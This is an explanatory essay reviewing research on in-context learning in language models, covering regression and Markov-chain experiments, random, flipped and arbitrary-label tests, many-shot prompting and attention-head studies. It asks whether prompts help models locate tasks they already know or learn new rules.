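Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on tasks they generate themselves. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each input was eight numbers. The answer was a weighted sum of them plus noise, and the eight coefficients defined the task. The researchers varied the number of tasks in training and gave each model up to 16 examples in a prompt.

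They compared the transformers with two exact methods. One uses the list of training tasks and averages over them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. The other is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting coefficients, which here allows them to take any value. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and at 32,768 it matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. Training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the list method when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above.

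This is surprising because the list method gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The transformers above the threshold did slightly worse on those tasks than they could have, and in exchange could solve tasks that had zero probability in their training data. So a trained model can assign positive probability to a task that wasn't in its training data. Xie and colleagues' experiment may have failed on new concepts because they used so few concepts, although their artificial text is too different from regression to be sure.

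Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the two ways of solving a task inside a two-layer transformer. Each task was a Markov chain instead of a regression problem. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. To recognise a stored chain, the transformer averages information about neighbouring symbols into a summary of the whole sequence, and a later layer converts the summary into predictions for that chain. When the researchers swapped in the summary from another chain, the predictions matched that chain instead. To estimate an unfamiliar chain, the transformer uses a different circuit, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came after them.

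With fewer than about 94 training chains, the transformer memorised them. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned to handle new chains, then lost this ability as it memorised the training chains. With more than 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the ability to last. The lower limit depends on which circuit forms faster, and the upper one on how many chains the network can store. But the two circuits don't correspond perfectly to locating and learning. With a large enough summary and enough variety in training, the summary circuit could handle new chains too. Finding a similar circuit in a language model therefore wouldn't prove that the model is choosing from a list.

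Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, revisited the regression problem with kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. These methods can't form circuits, but they go through similar stages as the training data grows. They first predict from the average training task, then approximate the general solution, and finally memorise the training tasks.

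Turnbull and Simon explain this by writing the memorising solution as a polynomial. Its simple terms depend on the average and spread of the training tasks, and alone they approximate the general solution. Its complicated terms encode the finer statistics that distinguish the training tasks from others. Kernel methods learn the simple terms first, so they can solve new tasks for a while before they memorise the training tasks. In this setting, the apparent ability to learn a new task is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

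This changes how to read the 2023 threshold, because the number of tasks may matter less than their distribution. In Turnbull and Simon's tests, a simple network solved new three-coefficient problems almost perfectly after training on only four tasks, chosen to be evenly spread. It showed no sign of memorising them after a billion training samples. They also trained transformers on 256 tasks adjusted to remove one of the finer statistics. Those transformers kept solving new tasks throughout training, while transformers trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorise. This supports the polynomial account for transformers, but it doesn't rule out separate circuits like those Gibson and colleagues found. The kernel results show only that a model can work without them.

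### From regression to language

These experiments show that a model trained only on prediction can fit rules that were not in its training data. They also show that a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence of how the model gets its answers, since both methods do well there. They don't show how often GPT-3 or a current model uses each method. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, so their threshold has no known counterpart in language. Turnbull and Simon's theory is limited to linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

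Tasks also appear much less evenly in text than in these training sets. French translation is very common and off-by-one addition is very rare, so the same language model could plausibly retrieve the first and piece together the second. A regression prompt also contains only numbers, whereas the wording, subject and answer options of a language prompt can all reveal the task. Researchers therefore have to change the answers in the demonstrations and keep the rest of the prompt the same to find out how much a language model uses the input-to-answer rule itself.

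## Experiments with wrong labels, arbitrary labels and new tasks

These experiments mostly use classification tasks, in which every answer is one of a few labels. Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews with a label for each, followed by a new review, "A warm and funny story". A researcher can leave the reviews alone and change the labels in three ways:

| Labels | "A great film" | "Dull throughout" | "I loved it" | "A wasted evening" | Answer if the examples only identify the task | Answer if the model follows the rule shown |
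|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | negative | negative | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | foo | bar | a guess | foo |

With correct labels, both explanations predict the same answer, so ordinary few-shot scores can't distinguish them. Random labels are a better test but not a decisive one, since a model that can learn from examples will also label a favorable film review "positive" if it detects no rule in them and defaults to its prior knowledge. Flipped labels are more informative because the two explanations predict opposite answers. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", a model needs the examples to determine which label goes with which kind of review, even if it can already classify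 reviews.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels on 12 models (six language models, each used in two ways). The largest was GPT-3. With 16 demonstrations, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. In follow-up tests on two smaller models, even demonstrations with only wrong answers were better than none, although one of the models lost nearly 10 points on classification.

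Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model picked the most probable label, which is the usual method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. These results gave task location much broader support than Reynolds and McDonell's French translations had.

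Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found out where the gains from demonstrations come from. They gave five correct demonstrations to four models trained to follow instructions, including ChatGPT, and compared each answer with the one the model gave without them. Much of the improvement came from answers that, without demonstrations, had used a label outside the permitted set or wording that the scoring program didn't recognise. Where the model had already given a valid label, the demonstrations corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. An instruction that listed the labels worked about as well as the demonstrations. Using wrong labels in the demonstrations hardly reduced the benefit to format, which helps explain why wrong labels did so little harm in the 2022 tests.

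But labels do matter. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test on Llama and Falcon models, using as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. They measured both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the correct label. When a model did better than chance on a task with correct labels, random labels almost always made it do worse. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, random labels lowered the largest Llama 2 model's average log likelihood for the correct label by 0.80. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of the correct label typically fell by more than half.

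Kossen and colleagues gave four reasons why the earlier study had missed this. It measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while a model becomes much less certain. It stopped at 16 demonstrations in most tests, and wrong labels do more damage as demonstrations are added. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly to wrong labels. Some of its models may also have performed close to chance, in which case wrong labels could do little further harm. Min and colleagues had noted that several were no better than chance on many datasets.

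### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this disagreement into two measurements. They measured task recognition by how well a model did with random labels. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that described the task. They noticed that models already associate "0" with "negative", so they reassigned these replacements for every test question. They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

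Task recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance. Task learning was weak in small models however many examples they had, but rose steeply in large ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones, while the largest LLaMA model did slightly worse with arbitrary labels. Task learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

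Both sides had therefore described real effects. Researchers would find mostly task recognition in small models given few examples, and much more task learning in large models given many.

The task-learning score still depends heavily on prior knowledge. If a model can already tell a good review from a bad one, it only has to learn which symbol stands for which kind of review. Two labels allow only two pairings, so the prompt may be supplying a single bit of information. The score shows that the model used the examples, but not that it learned to judge sentiment from them.

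### When the examples contradict the model

To follow flipped labels, a model must go against the usual meaning of a word. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the original labels, so with every label flipped, a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. In that condition, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models changed little, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. They concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger.

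They also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions trained to follow instructions. The Flan versions were better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following flipped labels, and their accuracy never fell below chance. Instruction training seems to have made these models rely more on the ordinary meanings of the label words. It doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 did so and belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained on instructions.

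Kossen and colleagues disputed both halves of the claim about scale, finding that smaller models did respond to flipped labels and that large ones didn't fully overcome their prior knowledge. The models could predict flipped labels better than chance, but they remained much less certain than with the usual labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as overriding prior knowledge. Wei and colleagues required a model's accuracy to fall well below 50%, whereas Kossen and colleagues expected the model to become as confident in the new rule as in the old one.

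More examples can nearly close the gap, at least for one model. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process a million tokens at once, to classify financial news as negative, neutral or positive. They rotated the three labels so that each meant something else. With few examples, the model did much worse than with the usual labels, but its accuracy approached the usual level as the number of examples rose to about 2,000. Its confidence first dropped and then rose sharply, possibly because it stopped applying one rule before it adopted another. Kossen and colleagues had expected the gap to remain however many examples were given, but their models couldn't take nearly so many.

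Small models with short prompts still get stuck partway. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Task | Correct, no examples | Correct, 8 correct examples | Correct, 8 flipped examples | Followed the flipped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
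| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

Krishna Kumar concluded that examples only refine what a small model already knows. The film reviews don't fit this very well, since eight examples moved about half the answers to the opposite label even though the prompt told the model to classify the sentiment as usual. The best evidence in the table for task recognition is QQP, where eight examples with wrong answers raised accuracy by 31 points. The examples must have helped in some way other than by showing the rule.

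The newest evidence suggests that whether a model follows flipped labels depends on more than its size. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of the open OLMo3 models from different points in pretraining. On eight datasets with flipped labels, the models switched back and forth during pretraining between following the examples and using the labels' ordinary meanings. The larger models followed the examples more often, and on one set of film reviews the small ones almost never did. Accuracy with correct labels stayed stable.

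The same study gave models solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model will answer 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it subtracts. The version of OLMo3 with 32 billion weights got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A result from one point in a model's training may therefore be weak evidence about models of that size. Wen and colleagues tested models before any instruction training, so their results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

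### Recognition and learning inside the model

If recognition and learning are separate processes, disabling one should leave the other largely intact. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tested this on attention heads, the components that Ye and colleagues had examined in off-by-one addition. Each head adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state. Each word in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a direction, and the model tends to output the words whose directions best match its state.

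Yang and colleagues gave each attention head two scores. The recognition score is high if much of the head's output lies in the space defined by the directions of the label words, such as "positive" and "negative". The learning score is high if the head's output within that space favours the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads by each score, mainly in Llama-3-8B, and averaged the results over seven datasets.

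Without the top recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from almost 100% to about 20%. Without the top learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%. As a control, Yang and colleagues disabled a random 3% of heads. They also recorded the output of the recognition heads on few-shot prompts and added it to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy to the few-shot level, so for these tasks much of the examples' effect came from pointing the model towards the right set of answers.

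Two further tests make it less likely that the "learning" heads favour the correct label using only what the model knew from pretraining. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example reviews, so that there was no rule to pick up, disabling these heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, disabling the heads still made performance worse. However, the heads don't correspond exactly to the two earlier scores, because "recognition" here means only finding the set of labels, while in Pan and colleagues' study it also included using prior knowledge to choose the right one.

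### Tasks that pretraining could not have supplied

Kossen and colleagues also built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model was given messages labelled by author and had to identify who had written a new one. Its pretraining data may well have covered author identification in general, but couldn't have shown how these two people write to each other. Every model they tried beat chance except one small Falcon model, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones.

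de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used nine formal tasks that rely as little as possible on language, such as checking whether a string contains "abcabb" or whether a path through a maze is valid. The four models included GPT-4o. Their accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests use. With enough examples, it hardly mattered if random words replaced the description of the task, so the models must have been getting much of what they needed from the examples.

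The results varied widely between tasks. On the string search, the best prompt averaged 94% accuracy, and the maximum possible was 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. On judging whether one string is the reverse of another, the best average was 61%, not far above guessing. Accuracy also fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. Conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse under this kind of shift on nearly every task where de Wynter tried them, so this is a demanding standard of robustness. The study left out reasoning models.

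Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts with up to 8,192 examples. In one task, the model read 20 binary digits and had to state, after each one, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Its accuracy rose over almost the whole range of prompt sizes and ended up higher than that of a small transformer trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples. In another task, the model had to assign lists of 16 or more random numbers to one of two classes, and it nearly matched a standard method that looks up the most similar examples. Pretraining could have taught the model what odd and even mean, but it had to learn from the prompt which lists belonged to which class.

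On competition mathematics, by contrast, giving the same model many unsolved problems, plus a few solved ones to show the format, helped at least as much as giving it the same problems with full solutions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to solve such problems and only needed to retrieve the relevant knowledge.

Their translation results differ from the French ones, where the right wording could replace the examples. When Gemini translated from English into Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, its score rose almost steadily as the number of sentence pairs grew from one to 997. The total gain was 15.3 points on a scale based on overlapping characters and words. For Kurdish, the gain was 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same pairs did about equally well for Bemba and slightly better for Kurdish. If the pairs had only shown Gemini which task to do, the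 hundredth would have added almost nothing. But Gemini already knew some Bemba, so it was not learning the language from scratch.

A prompt can also supply new facts without any solved examples. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on documents that experts wrote, altered or took from obscure sources, such as the laws of an invented country. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, GPT-5.1, the best model when the benchmark was released in February 2026, solved 23.7%. That score is too old to show what current models can do, but almost all the successes must have depended on information in the prompt. This is evidence of learning from documents rather than from demonstrations.

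### Is following new labels a familiar task too?

A defender of task location can reply that pretraining text is full of codes, glossaries and answer keys, so a model may have learned a general procedure for working out which symbol stands for what. A prompt with "foo" and "bar" would then only trigger that procedure. Pan and colleagues accepted that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats few-shot learning as one case of a much wider ability, which models acquire in training whenever earlier text helps them predict later text.

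The model very probably learned the procedure in pretraining, which is what meta-learning ordinarily means. The prompt may still teach it something. Even if all learning is in some sense locating something already known, a person who knows how to use a glossary still has to read a particular glossary to find out what its words mean.

Tasks differ in how much information the prompt has to supply. For film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar", the prompt may need to supply only one bit, which label means positive. Four news topics with arbitrary labels can be paired with those labels in 24 ways. To classify lists of 16 random numbers, the model needs information about how all 16 affect the answer. To identify which of two people wrote a private message, it needs some information about their habits. Reynolds and McDonell's account fits the film reviews fairly well and the last two tasks badly.

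A model can also apply a learned procedure to tasks it wasn't trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers on a limited range of linear functions. Once that range was varied enough, the transformers could handle functions outside it.

Pretraining still affects how easily a model learns a new rule. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned the usual labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones most slowly. The models also gave more weight to recent examples. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, their answers leaned towards whichever kind came last.
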